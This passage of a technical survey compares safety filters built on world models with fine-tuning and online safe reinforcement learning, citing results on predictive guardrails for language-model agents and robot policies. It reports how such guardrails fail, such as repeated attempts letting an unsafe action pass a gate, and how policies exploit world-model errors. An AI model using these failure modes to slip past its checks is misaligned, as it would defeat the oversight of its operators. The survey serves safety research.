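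Predicting the next state mainly reduced false alarms. On ASSE-Security, a version that instead scored the current state detected almost as many unsafe runs (76.1%) but flagged 25.4% of the safe ones.

In a live test, a GPT-5.1 agent used simulated tools on 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases:

| Guardrail | Unsafe cases handled safely | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 94.2% |
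| SafePred | 41.7% | 67.3% |
| TS-Guard, a trained action checker | 66.7% | 90.4% |
| DreamGuard | 72.9% | 90.4% |

DreamGuard leads TS-Guard by three cases. DreamGuard takes about 25 ms per check, while SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds in Lin and colleagues' offline tests. SafePred did poorly here, unlike in its own evaluation, but this test measures safety only on unsafe cases, while compliance on OS-Harm includes many tasks that the agent handles safely without help.

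### Three ways to use a prediction

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examined what the prediction itself contributes. They compared three modes:

- **No prediction:** the agent acts on its own reasoning.
- **Advisory prediction:** the agent may ask a world model about an action and may ignore the answer.
- **Binding prediction:** the world model checks eligible actions before execution, and the agent must revise any that it blocks.

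In the main tests, the same language model served as policy and world model. HarnessAudit covers digital workflows with limits on tools, files and the flow of information. Its safety score runs from 0 to 100 and falls with each violation, up to a cap. IS-Bench consists of simulated household tasks, where safe success means that the agent completed the task and passed the safety checks. Each cell gives the results without prediction, with advisory prediction and with binding prediction:

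| Model | Workflow safety score | Workflow completion score | Safe household success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0% / 24.2% / 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4% / 20.0% / 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3% / 28.9% / 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5% / 22.0% / 26.0% |

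Binding prediction improved workflow safety for all four models, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but made GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra complete less of their work. On the household tasks, it clearly increased safe success only for Gemini. It used 6.3 times as many tokens as running without prediction on the workflows and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks.

Small differences in the table may be noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the world model in the advisory household runs, yet its safe success was 5.5 points lower than in the runs without prediction. Either results vary by that much between runs, or offering the tool changed the agent's behaviour.

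The world model's advice also changed actions far more often than it made them safe. In the workflows, agents consulted the model in 25% to 47% of runs. They changed their next action after 88% to 95% of consultations, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was 0% to 20%. In one case, an agent filed a compliance report after receiving a predicted risk of zero, and the benchmark recorded the filing as an access violation.

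Using a different language model as the predictor improved safety less than using the policy model itself. With Qwen3.5-27B as the policy, binding prediction raised workflow safety by 8.3 points when Qwen also made the predictions, by 2.7 with Gemini-3.7-Flash and by 3.7 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These results show that using a second model is not a reliable remedy for shared blind spots, but they don't rule out such blind spots, because the models also differ in how well they predict.

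### Predictions further ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven world models on recorded runs, up to six actions ahead for the workflows and three for the household tasks. Several detected far fewer risky actions after the first step, even though their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. When risky actions are rare, a model can miss most of them and still have high accuracy. If 10% of actions are risky and a model detects only 30% of them, with no false alarms, its accuracy is still 93%.

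The world model's errors grow over the horizon, and to judge an action five steps ahead, it must also predict what the agent will do in between. The decline in detection rate therefore combines errors about consequences with errors about the agent's choices. The decline varied between models, and Qwen-AgentWorld's detection rate stayed comparatively stable when it judged the later action directly.

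### When corrupted predictions still help

To find out whether agents used the content of the predictions, Zhao and colleagues altered the feedback in the binding mode. For Qwen3.5-27B on the workflows:

| Feedback | Safety score | Completion score |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced with irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Risk judgement reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
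| Result of running the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The gate still used the original risk judgement to block actions in the test with irrelevant text, so the result isn't evidence that the predictions don't matter. The same is true of three other corruptions, which removed the explanation, scrambled its key words or replaced it with filler. These tests show that blocking can improve safety without a useful explanation, but not that a gate works equally well with random judgements.

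Only the reversed version changed what the gate blocked. In this test, Gemini scored 100 for safety but 4.7 for completion. A reversed gate blocks the many harmless actions, so the high safety score probably reflects how little the agent did, and it is misleading on its own.

The sandbox runs each action in a separate copy of the environment and checks the real outcome, which removes most of the error in predicting one step. This was no better than a normal prediction for Qwen, but it raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 and its completion score from 88.2 to 89.7. Better one-step predictions can therefore help some agents considerably, although violations remained even with the sandbox.

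Repeated checks can also let an unsafe action through. In a household task, an agent proposed pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and advised switching off the strip, which the simulator didn't allow. The agent then proposed pouring again. This time the world model estimated the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, although the strip was still on. Each new attempt gives an unsafe action another chance to pass, just as each extra candidate does. A builder should keep the earlier rejection in force until the hazard has changed.

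### Why the results differ

| | SafePred, tested by Chen and colleagues | DreamGuard, tested by Lin and colleagues | Binding prediction, tested by Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Prompted language model | Small latent model trained on labelled hazards | Prompted language model |
| Response to a rejected action | New action and revised plan | Hold or block | New action |
| Safety | WASP compliance from 54.8% to 97.6% | Unsafe cases handled safely from 18.8% to 72.9% | Workflows up for all four models; household tasks mixed |
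| Task performance | WASP success from 63.1% to 97.6% | Harmless tasks completed from 94.2% to 90.4% | Workflow completion down by up to 8.4 points |
| Cost | 1.9 times the tokens | 25 ms per check | 3.2 to 6.3 times the tokens |

The type of hazard could explain much of the difference. A prompt injection is often visible in the current observation, and blocking it can return the agent to its task, which improves both safety and success. In a workflow, the forbidden step may be part of the agent's route to the goal, so blocking it can leave the task unfinished. Household hazards also depend on physical details that a text description may omit.

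How an agent responds to a rejection may also matter. SafePred's revised plan carries a warning into later steps, while Zhao and colleagues' agents mainly revise the current action. Without plan revision, SafePred's compliance on the 44 long-term tasks fell from 44 to 41, which suggests that plan revision helps, but the difference is small.

DreamGuard achieves its good result with little overhead, plausibly because it has learned from labelled hazards which sequences end badly, whereas a general language model has to interpret the rules afresh at each step. Like any trained safety test, it may need new labels for new kinds of hazard.

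None of these safety tests compares several candidates at the same decision. SafePred's algorithm allows this, but Chen and colleagues set the number of candidates to one. The results therefore show how a predictive gate affects a language-model agent, with or without revision, but not how much safer the agent would be if it chose among several imagined outcomes.

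## How it compares with fine-tuning the policy

A filter adds computation to every decision, in the form of imagined rollouts for a robot or extra tokens for a language-model agent. Fine-tuning changes the policy's weights so that the policy proposes better actions on its own. The training signal can come from new demonstrations, trial and error on the real robot, or rollouts in a world model.

| Approach | Computation | Effect of world-model errors | Main risk |
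|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on new demonstrations | Once | None | The demonstrations don't show what to avoid |
| Fine-tuning on real trial and error | Once, plus robot time | None | Accidents during training |
| Fine-tuning on imagined rollouts | Once, often on many GPUs | They shape the weights | The policy succeeds only in imagination |
| Frozen policy with a filter | At every decision | They can change any decision | The filter is wrong, late or unavailable |

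Demonstrations rarely show a policy what to avoid. In *SafeDojo*'s (2026) tests, a VLA that had learned only from collision-free demonstrations still hit an obstacle in 36% of simulated episodes. Demonstrations also depend on the skill of the person giving them. In *Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people remotely controlled a robot to toss a ball into a bucket, and only 16.5% of their throws went in. A policy that learned from demonstrations succeeded on 23.3% of its throws.

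Real trial and error lets the policy learn from its own mistakes, but it requires the robot to make those mistakes in the real world. In Luo and colleagues' tests on three real tasks, a method that learns this way succeeded on average 44.2% of the time, compared with 40.3% for training on demonstrations alone.

### The break-even point

Suppose that fine-tuning takes $G$ GPU-hours and filtering takes $s$ extra GPU-seconds per decision. The two cost the same after

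$$N = \frac{3600\,G}{s}$$

decisions. With 500 GPU-hours of training and 3 GPU-seconds per decision, that is 600,000 decisions. A robot that does 100 tasks a day, with 20 decisions each, gets there in 300 days. A fleet of 100 such robots gets there in three.

The comparison depends heavily on the type of world model. Crosby and colleagues measured 44 ms for a batch of 256 latent rollouts. At that speed, a single robot would have to make about 41 million decisions, which would take 56 years, before its filter had used as much GPU time as 500 GPU-hours of fine-tuning. The filter also compares well when the safety rules change often. If they change every month and each change requires another 500 GPU-hours of training, the single robot's filter uses a tenth as much GPU time as retraining, even at 3 GPU-seconds per decision. This assumes that the filter needs only a new threshold after each change.

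Luo and colleagues trained their policy for about eight hours on 48 data-centre GPUs, or about 384 GPU-hours, not counting the initial training of the policy and world model.

The break-even calculation leaves out the resources needed to build a world model, which both filtering and training in imagination require. It also leaves out human work, such as giving demonstrations and resetting the scene. And it counts all GPU-seconds equally, even though training can run overnight in a data centre, whereas a filter has to run while the robot waits.

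### Training a diffusion policy in imagination

Chandra, Nematollahi and colleagues (2025), in *DiWA*, fine-tuned diffusion policies without any further robot motion. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a Dreamer-type world model on play data, in which a person moves the robot around without a set task. The simulated version used six hours of play, or about 500,000 steps.
2. Train a separate policy for each skill on 50 demonstrations. The policy receives the world model's latent state as input.
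3. Train a classifier to recognise success from the latent state.
4. Freeze the world model, roll out the policy inside it and update the policy's weights by reinforcement learning, with the classifier's output as the reward.

In the last stage, each denoising step counts as a separate action. Its probability is easy to calculate, so the training algorithm can make the steps that led to success more likely.

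On eight simulated tasks, such as closing a drawer or switching on a light, the average success rate rose from 55% to 84%. Fine-tuning by trial and error in the simulator itself needed 2.4 million steps in total to match this, or 7.9 million when the policy worked directly from images. At the pace of the play data, those steps would take about 29 and 95 hours of robot motion, excluding resets. With enough steps, though, trial and error could match or exceed DiWA's results. Chandra and colleagues also tested three skills on a real robot, using a world model trained on four hours of real play, and success improved on all three.

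The policy can also learn to exploit errors in the world model. To limit this, Chandra and colleagues add a penalty for actions that the original policy would be unlikely to take:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \log \pi_{\text{pre}}(a^{k-1} \mid z, a^k)\Big]$$

Here, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the reinforcement-learning loss, $\pi_{\text{pre}}$ is the original policy, $z$ is the latent state, and $a^k$ is the action with $k$ denoising steps left. With $\alpha = 0$, the policy did very well in imagined rollouts, but its success rate dropped considerably in the simulator, which served as the real environment. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it hardly improved on the original policy. Most tasks used $\alpha = 0.05$.

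The best amount of training also varied, from one to three million imagined steps across four tasks from another benchmark. Chandra and colleagues therefore warn that a team has to test intermediate versions of the policy on the real robot, since a policy that improves in imagined rollouts may not improve in reality.

### Training a VLA to avoid collisions

DiWA rewards only task success. SafeDojo adds a safety cost and trains a VLA with seven billion parameters inside a video world model with 14 billion. From each starting image, the VLA and the world model generate 16 imagined trajectories. A classifier scores the predicted frames for task success, and a small network estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step. The cost $c_i$ of a trajectory is the average of its 16 highest probabilities, so a short dangerous stretch still raises the cost when the rest of the trajectory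 is safe.

The problem is a constrained Markov decision process, with a limit of 0.2 on the average cost. Training makes a trajectory's actions more likely if its score $A_i$ is positive:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r} - \lambda\,\frac{c_i-\bar c}{\sigma_c}, \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + 0.05\,(\bar c - 0.2)\}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of trajectory $i$, bars denote averages and sigmas denote standard deviations over the 16 trajectories, and $\lambda$ is the weight on safety. The weight rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

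But it changes slowly. At an average cost of 0.3, each update adds only 0.005, and training lasted 20 to 100 updates, so the starting value matters a lot. On one task, starting values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 led to safe success rates of 38%, 58% and 26%. The researchers chose 0.2, and because this task is also part of the benchmark, the reported result for it may be slightly inflated.

The world model and the collision network were trained on 1,500 simulated trajectories for each group of four tasks, and half of those trajectories contained collisions. The benchmark, SafeLIBERO, has two levels. In Level I, which was used for all training, an obstacle is close to the target object. In Level II, the obstacle is farther away but in the robot's path.

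*SafeDojo* also reports results for AEGIS, a safety filter that adjusts the actions of the same starting policy using the measured geometry of the scene. The table shows averages over 16 tasks:

| Method | No collision, Level I | Task success, Level I | Safe success, Level I | No collision, Level II | Task success, Level II | Safe success, Level II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 63.9% | 52.1% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 52.1% | 43.4% |
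| Demonstrations and AEGIS filter | 81.5% | 32.4% | 28.5% | 88.5% | 33.1% | 30.5% |
| Demonstrations and SafeDojo training | 72.8% | 64.5% | 53.3% | 73.8% | 57.0% | 49.6% |

The filter prevented more collisions than fine-tuning, but the robot completed far fewer tasks. Fine-tuning improved both safety and task success. It raised the share of collision-free episodes by nine points on Level I but only three on Level II, while the filter raised it by about 18 on both. Fine-tuning's smaller gain on Level II suggests that part of what the policy learned was specific to the obstacle positions in training. AEGIS uses no world model and doesn't choose among the policy's samples, so these results are weak evidence of how a filter with imagined rollouts would perform.

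On a real robot, with ten trials on each of five tasks, the SafeDojo policies completed 35 of 50 trials without touching the obstacle, compared with five for the policy trained only on demonstrations and eight for AEGIS. WoVR, which trains in a world model for task success alone, completed 33 trials, but only 11 of them safely.

A policy can meet the cost limit in imagined rollouts and still be unsafe. The selected policy's predicted cost averaged 0.10, half the limit, yet the SafeDojo policies collided in 27% of Level I episodes. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the cost is an average of predicted contact probabilities and the 27% is the share of episodes with a collision. The collision labels also don't record how hard the contact was.

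### Where the world model's mistakes end up

Suppose 1% of the chunks a policy proposes contain a grasp that breaks a glass, but the world model wrongly predicts that the grasp is safe and rates it above everything else. A filter that chooses among 16 candidates will execute the grasp in about 15% of decisions, because none of the candidates contain it in the other 85%. Fine-tuning the policy in the same world model has no such limit and could make the grasp the policy's usual choice.

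The mistake is also easier to correct with a filter. Once the team fixes the world model, the filter immediately stops choosing the grasp, but the trained policy keeps using that grasp until someone retrains the policy. A filter can also compare its last prediction with the next camera image and become more cautious if they disagree. Training in imagination offers no such check, because the policy may take hundreds of thousands of imagined steps before the robot moves. The earlier retraining experiment with CtrlWorld showed that the damage can be severe.

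Fine-tuning also has advantages. Each update combines many rollouts, so random prediction errors partly cancel out, while a filter often relies on a single rollout per candidate. A team can also test the trained policy on a real robot and discard it if it has learned something dangerous. After deployment, the trained policy no longer depends on predictions, whereas a filter still does, and the robot may at any time encounter an object that the world model mispredicts.

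Systematic errors in the world model affect both methods. If the model always predicts that a gripper will keep hold of a slippery cup, fine-tuning on more imagined rollouts won't correct the error, and the filter will make the same mistake at every decision.

### Why the world model has to change with the policy

As a policy improves, it reaches states that the world model's training data hardly covers. Luo and colleagues tested how much this matters using Rollback, a method that trains π0.5 on comparisons between imagined actions.

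Rollback starts from a moment in the middle of a recorded run of the real robot. The policy proposes alternative chunks from that moment, the world model rolls them out, and a trained classifier labels each rollout a success or a failure. A chunk's value is the share of its continuations that succeed. Rollback divides this by the value of the best alternative from the same moment and converts the result into a grade from 1 to 5. If one push succeeds in three of four continuations and another in one of four, they get grades of 5 and 2. The policy learns to produce chunks for each grade, and at deployment the system always sets the grade to 5.

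Meanwhile, the robot keeps running the latest policy, and its real runs serve to retrain the world model. In the ablation, Luo and colleagues stopped this retraining but continued to train the policy:

| Task | World model frozen | World model retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Tossing a ball into a bucket | 24 of 90 | 36 of 90 |
| Pulling blocks from a tower | 97 of 150 | 104 of 150 |

The policy had started at 23 successful throws out of 90 on the ball task, and eight hours of training with a frozen world model added only one more. The difference on the block task is small enough to be due to chance, but the robot pulled out an average of 2.6 blocks in a row with the retrained model and 1.9 with the frozen one.

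Luo and colleagues also compared the two models' predictions in a game of tabletop curling. The average pixel error was 19.5 for the frozen model and 13.0 for the retrained one. In one example, the frozen model's prediction showed a stone moving after it had already stopped, which would change the score of the imagined shot. The retrained model was trained on these test runs, so the comparison overstates how well it would predict new ones.

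Rollback averaged a 57.9% success rate across all three tasks, compared with 46.7% for a method that trained on ordinary forward rollouts in the same world model and 44.2% for one that trained through real trial and error. The comparison with real trial and error is less clear. On two of the tasks, Rollback's training began at exactly the success rates reported for that method, so Rollback may have had more training in total.

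Like fine-tuning, a filter changes which states the robot reaches, so its world model also needs new data. This is less urgent with a filter because the candidate actions still come from the same policy.

### Updating the weights before each action

Deb, Wright and Banerjee (2026), in *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models*, describe a method between filtering and fine-tuning. Like a filter, it uses the world model at every decision, but it changes the policy's weights $\psi$ instead of choosing among actions. From the current state, it rolls the policy out for $H$ imagined steps and moves the weights in the direction that increases the predicted return:

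$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + \eta\,\nabla_\psi\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j r(\tilde s_j,\tilde a_j) + \gamma^H Q(\tilde s_H,\tilde a_H)\Big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $r$ is a learned reward model, and $Q$ is a critic that estimates the reward after the last imagined step. The system then executes the updated policy's first action and repeats the process in the next state.

The average score rose from 93.9 to 98.5 on 15 datasets of simulated running and hopping, and from 77.6 to 85.1 on six maze datasets. The method also did better than adjusting the action sequence directly without changing the weights. The time per action increased from 0.4 ms to almost 200 ms. A faster version, which predicts each next state in a single pass instead of ten denoising steps, kept much of the gain.

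For safety, this method combines drawbacks of both approaches. It needs the world model at every decision, and it leaves no fixed policy to test. The published algorithm doesn't restore the original weights between decisions, so a bad update can affect later actions. Deb and colleagues found that larger or more frequent updates could amplify model errors on the hopping task, where a fall ends the episode. Reloading the original weights before each decision would stop mistakes from accumulating. The method also has no safety condition, so a filter would still need to check its final action.

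### Forgetting, retesting and the extra component

DiWA and SafeDojo both train a separate policy for each task, so their results don't show how much fine-tuning for one task weakens a policy's other skills. Using separate policies avoids this problem but gives up the advantage of a general policy. The SafeDojo benchmark alone required 16 sets of weights.

Fine-tuning one policy with 20 skills requires retesting every skill after each change to the weights, which takes 6,000 clean episodes at 300 per skill. A filter also requires retesting, because a new threshold or world model changes how the robot behaves, but it leaves the policy's own skills intact.

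The safety filter has to work at every decision. If it doesn't finish in time for 0.4% of decisions, about 8% of tasks with 20 decisions will include at least one unchecked action or fallback. A fine-tuned policy doesn't depend on a filter, but it also has nothing to block the dangerous actions it proposes.

Which failure is worse depends on the task. Fine-tuning is attractive for a robot that repeats one task in a fixed place, because the team can test the fine-tuned policy thoroughly and spread the training effort over many decisions. A filter suits a general-purpose robot whose surroundings and rules keep changing.

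### Filter first, then train

A team can also use the filter to collect training data for the policy:

1. Run the frozen policy with the filter and record each observation, the nominal chunk, the executed chunk and the real outcome.
2. Select the episodes that were both safe and successful in reality.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the policy to imitate the executed chunks, mixed with older data to limit forgetting.
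4. Retrain the world model on the new runs, including the failures, and recalibrate the filter.
5. Test the new policy and deploy it with the filter still active.

If training works, the policy's first proposal will pass more often. For a filter like Bolla's, if rejections fell from 5% to 1% of decisions, the average number of rollouts would fall from 1.75 to 1.15. The policy also learns to continue from the states that interventions lead to, which could reduce stalling.

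The selection in step 2 has to use real outcomes. If it used predicted ones, the policy would learn to imitate the filter's false accepts. Interventions also need extra weight in training. In Bolla's tests, the filter changed fewer than 5% of decisions, so most of the data would only teach the policy what it already does. Stops and retreats need separate treatment, or the policy may learn to stop when it should continue.

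Even when fine-tuned on real outcomes, the new policy may produce more of the actions that the world model overrates, because the filter favoured those actions during data collection. The old error rates would then no longer apply, so step 4 includes recalibration.

Rollback provides indirect support for this approach. It also uses a world model to compare a policy's own proposals, then trains the policy on the results. The gains carried over to a real robot that no longer made these comparisons. But Rollback compares actions during training rather than deployment and optimises task success without a safety condition, so its results don't show whether a policy trained on filtered behaviour would be safer.

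## How it compares with online safe reinforcement learning

In online safe reinforcement learning, the policy keeps learning after deployment. The robot acts in its real environment, records rewards and costs, and updates the policy's weights to earn more reward while keeping the expected cost under a limit. This problem is called a constrained Markov decision process. SafeDojo solves such a problem inside a world model, so its robot causes no accidents during that training, whereas an online learner learns partly from accidents it causes.

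### The Lagrangian method

The most common approach turns the cost limit into a price:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ J^R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J^C(\pi) - d\big)$$

$J^R$ is the expected reward per episode, $J^C$ the expected cost and $d$ the limit. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much reward one unit of cost is worth. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the policy and use the recorded rewards and costs to change its weights, so that reward minus $\lambda$ times cost goes up.
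2. Measure the average cost per episode, $\hat J^C$.
3. Raise $\lambda$ if that cost is above the limit and lower it if it is below, with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J^C - d)\}$$

Suppose that a robot can cross a room in three ways. Moving fast earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 6 per episode, medium speed earns 8 at a cost of 3, and slow movement earns 5 at a cost of 1. The limit is 2, the step size is 0.4 and the multiplier starts at zero. If the policy finds the best behaviour in every round, training goes like this:

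| Round | Multiplier | Score, fast | Score, medium | Score, slow | Behaviour | Cost | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 5 | Fast | 6 | 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 3.4 | Slow | 1 | 1.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 3.8 | Medium | 3 | 1.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 |

From here on, the robot alternates between slow and medium. Its average cost is exactly 2, so it meets the limit, although every other round exceeds it. With a step size of 0.2, the first five rounds would all exceed the limit. Real training takes longer because the policy needs many episodes to adapt to each new multiplier.

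*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) uses two refinements. The PID Lagrangian method, which reduces such swings, also accounts for how much excess cost has built up and how fast the cost is rising. The augmented Lagrangian method adds a penalty that grows with the square of the excess, so large violations count for more.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, restricts each update instead of adjusting a price. It estimates how a small change in the weights would affect reward and cost, then picks the change that promises the most reward without breaking the limit. If the policy is already over the limit and no small change would fix that, CPO ignores reward and takes a step that reduces cost. Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *FOSP*, give the formula for this step:

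$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1} b}}\; H^{-1} b$$

Here $\theta$ contains the policy's weights, $b$ is the gradient of the cost, $H$ describes how quickly the policy's behaviour changes with its weights, and $\delta$ is the largest change allowed in one update, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The estimates are accurate only for small changes and come from a limited number of episodes, so a policy can still exceed the cost limit.

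### What an average cost limit permits

Most of the experiments below use Safety-Gymnasium, a simulator in which small robots must reach targets, press buttons or push boxes without touching obstacles or entering marked zones. Huang and colleagues combine all violations into one cost and set a limit of 2 per episode of 1,000 steps. A policy with no violations in 98 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of two others averages 2 per episode.

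The average also depends on how the team measures harm. In Cao and colleagues' experiments with a real robot arm, each time step in which the arm pushes an obstacle adds 1 to the measured harm, no matter how hard the contact is. A long, gentle push therefore counts as more harm than a short blow that breaks something.

The limit doesn't apply to every episode during learning either. A robot has to learn which actions are dangerous, and its average cost while learning can be many times the final cost.

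### SafeDreamer

SafeDreamer adds a cost prediction to a Dreamer-type world model. It starts with recordings of random actions, then alternates between training on its recordings and collecting new ones. Huang and colleagues tested versions that use the world model in different ways.

One version plans at every decision. It samples 500 action sequences, rolls each out for 15 steps and fits a new sampling distribution to the best ones, repeating this six times. If enough sequences meet the cost limit, it ranks those by predicted reward. Otherwise, it ranks all sequences by predicted cost, lowest first. This is close to the selection rule for a frozen policy, except that the candidates come from a different source.

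The planner estimates an episode's cost by multiplying the average predicted cost per step by the episode's length. With 1,000 steps and a limit of 2, a 15-step rollout can have a total predicted cost of at most 0.03. A single predicted contact exceeds that, so the limit on average cost works almost like a hard filter here. Huang and colleagues avoided a limit of zero because the cost model predicts a small cost even in safe states, so the planner would have rejected every rollout.

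Another version uses the world model only to train the policy, with the augmented Lagrangian method, and doesn't plan while acting. On five image-based tasks, after two million steps, it earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, with 94.3% less safety cost. At 15 actions per second, two million steps would take a real robot 37 hours, not counting resets.

Huang and colleagues also trained the system for four million steps to drive a simulated car. It reached its destination in all ten tests, with an average cost of 2.2 per episode. A policy trained with a simple penalty in its reward arrived 72% of the time, at a cost of 14.1. The trained car waited for gaps in dense traffic. However, the tests used the same road as the training, with other vehicles in new positions.

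### Switching between planning and the learned policy

Plans are only as good as the world model, and a learned policy may miss a better action that a short search would find. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, combine the two in a system called SPOWL. At each decision, it works as follows:

1. The policy, which trains with the augmented Lagrangian method, supplies several action sequences. The world model rolls them out for three steps, and learned value functions estimate the reward and cost after that.
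2. The planner samples other sequences and keeps those with at least the average reward and at most the average cost of the policy's own sequences.
3. It uses the best of these to sample again and eventually settles on one action.
4. The robot executes the planned action only if the value functions rate it at least as high on reward and no worse on cost than the policy's action. Otherwise, it executes the policy's action.

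The cost threshold therefore moves with the policy. Latyshev and colleagues found that a low fixed threshold kept the robot from exploring, so it hardly learned, while a high one led to many more violations. But with a relative threshold, if all the policy's sequences are dangerous, one that is slightly less dangerous can still pass.

Planning supplied more than 60% of the executed actions. It helped most in simple tasks and in pushing objects. For a four-legged robot, which is harder to model, the policy alone learned faster. On most tasks, combining planning with the policy earned more reward than using either alone.

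After five million steps on a basic task of driving to targets, the results were:

| Method | Cost limit | Reward | Final cost per episode | Average cost per 1,000 steps of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, no safety | None | 27.5 | 52.3 | 51.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 22.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25 | 14.5 | 19.7 | 36.1 |
| CPO | 25 | 19.2 | 31.0 | 27.5 |
| SafeDreamer | Near zero | 12.0 | 10.3 | 16.0 |
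| SPOWL | Near zero | 26.9 | 1.5 | 13.3 |

PPO-Lagrangian applies the Lagrangian method to a standard learning algorithm that uses no world model. It still exceeded the limit of 2 at the end on five of the seven tasks. On the other two, it earned almost no reward, so the robot was safe mainly because it made little progress on the tasks.

The last column shows cost during training. SPOWL's was nine times its final cost and added up to about 66,500 over five million steps. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations early in training remain a problem.

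Rankings of these methods depend on the setup. SafeDreamer did poorly here with distance readings as input, but Cao and colleagues report that its planning version reached a reward of 20.1 and a cost of 0.6 on the same task with images as input, after only half a million steps.

### Starting from a policy that is already cautious

Cao and colleagues make early learning safer by training on recordings first. For each simulated task, their system, FOSP, learned a world model and a policy from 600 trajectories, 200 each from a safe, an unsafe and a random policy. It then learned online for 500,000 steps.

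During this phase, FOSP freezes the original policy and trains a new one alongside it. Each proposes an action, and the system picks one at random, with a higher probability for the action with the better balance of estimated reward and cost:

$$P(a_k) = \frac{e^{\tilde Q(a_k)/\alpha}}{e^{\tilde Q(a_1)/\alpha} + e^{\tilde Q(a_2)/\alpha}}$$

$\tilde Q$ is the estimated reward minus the estimated cost, each as a fraction of its maximum. It sets only a soft preference, so the riskier action always has some chance of being chosen. Taken literally, the published temperature $\alpha = 10$ makes the odds between two actions nearly even. If the scores lie between −1 and 1, even the largest possible difference gives the better action only a 55% chance.

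The table gives the average cost per episode at different points of online learning. The last column shows the same method without the training on recordings:

| Task | Start | 20,000 steps | 100,000 steps | 500,000 steps | 500,000 steps, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching targets | 1.5 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Pressing buttons among moving obstacles | 9.6 | 8.6 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
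| Pushing a box | 18.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Reaching targets among more obstacles | 7.6 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| The same with a three-wheeled car | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.1 |

The cost more than doubled on the first task before it fell. On the others, it fell from the start, and training on recordings led to a much lower cost than learning from scratch.

Cao and colleagues also compared FOSP with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. CPO had an average cost of 51.8 and PPO-Lagrangian 27.7 after ten million steps, compared with 0.54 for FOSP. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian followed an older test protocol, for which Huang and colleagues give the usual cost limit as 25. PPO-Lagrangian was therefore close to its limit, and part of the gap reflects a looser target rather than a worse method.

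In the test on a real arm, the robot had to reach a target without touching obstacles. It learned from 200 remotely controlled runs, 50 of which included a collision, and was then fine-tuned in new scenes. When the obstacles had a new shape, it hit an obstacle in 50% of trials before fine-tuning, 40% during it and 20% afterwards. With more obstacles, the collision rates were 60%, 40% and 20%. Each rate comes from 20 trials.

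Learning was no more dangerous in these scenes than running the original policy. But a team unwilling to deploy a policy that collides in 50% of trials would still have to accept collisions in 40% of the learning trials. After learning, 20% of trials still ended in a collision, which fits poorly with the paper's claim that the robot completes these tasks safely.

### Adapting without changing the weights

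A policy can also learn from experience while its weights stay fixed. In-context reinforcement learning does this by giving the policy the history of its earlier attempts, including their rewards and costs, as part of its input. Training on many different tasks teaches the policy to use this history, so its behavior on a new task changes over repeated attempts.

SCARED, which Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, introduce, adds a cost budget $\delta$ for each attempt. During training, it penalises only attempts with an expected cost above the budget, and it sets the multiplier by the worst one:

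$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\Big\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,\max_k\big(J^C_k - \delta\big)\Big\}$$

$J^C_k$ is the expected cost of attempt $k$. Suppose the budget is 2 and three successive attempts have expected costs of 4, 1 and 1. Their average is within the budget, so a limit on the average would not change the multiplier. SCARED raises it because the first attempt exceeds the budget by 2. This matters because the agent knows least about a new task in its first attempt.

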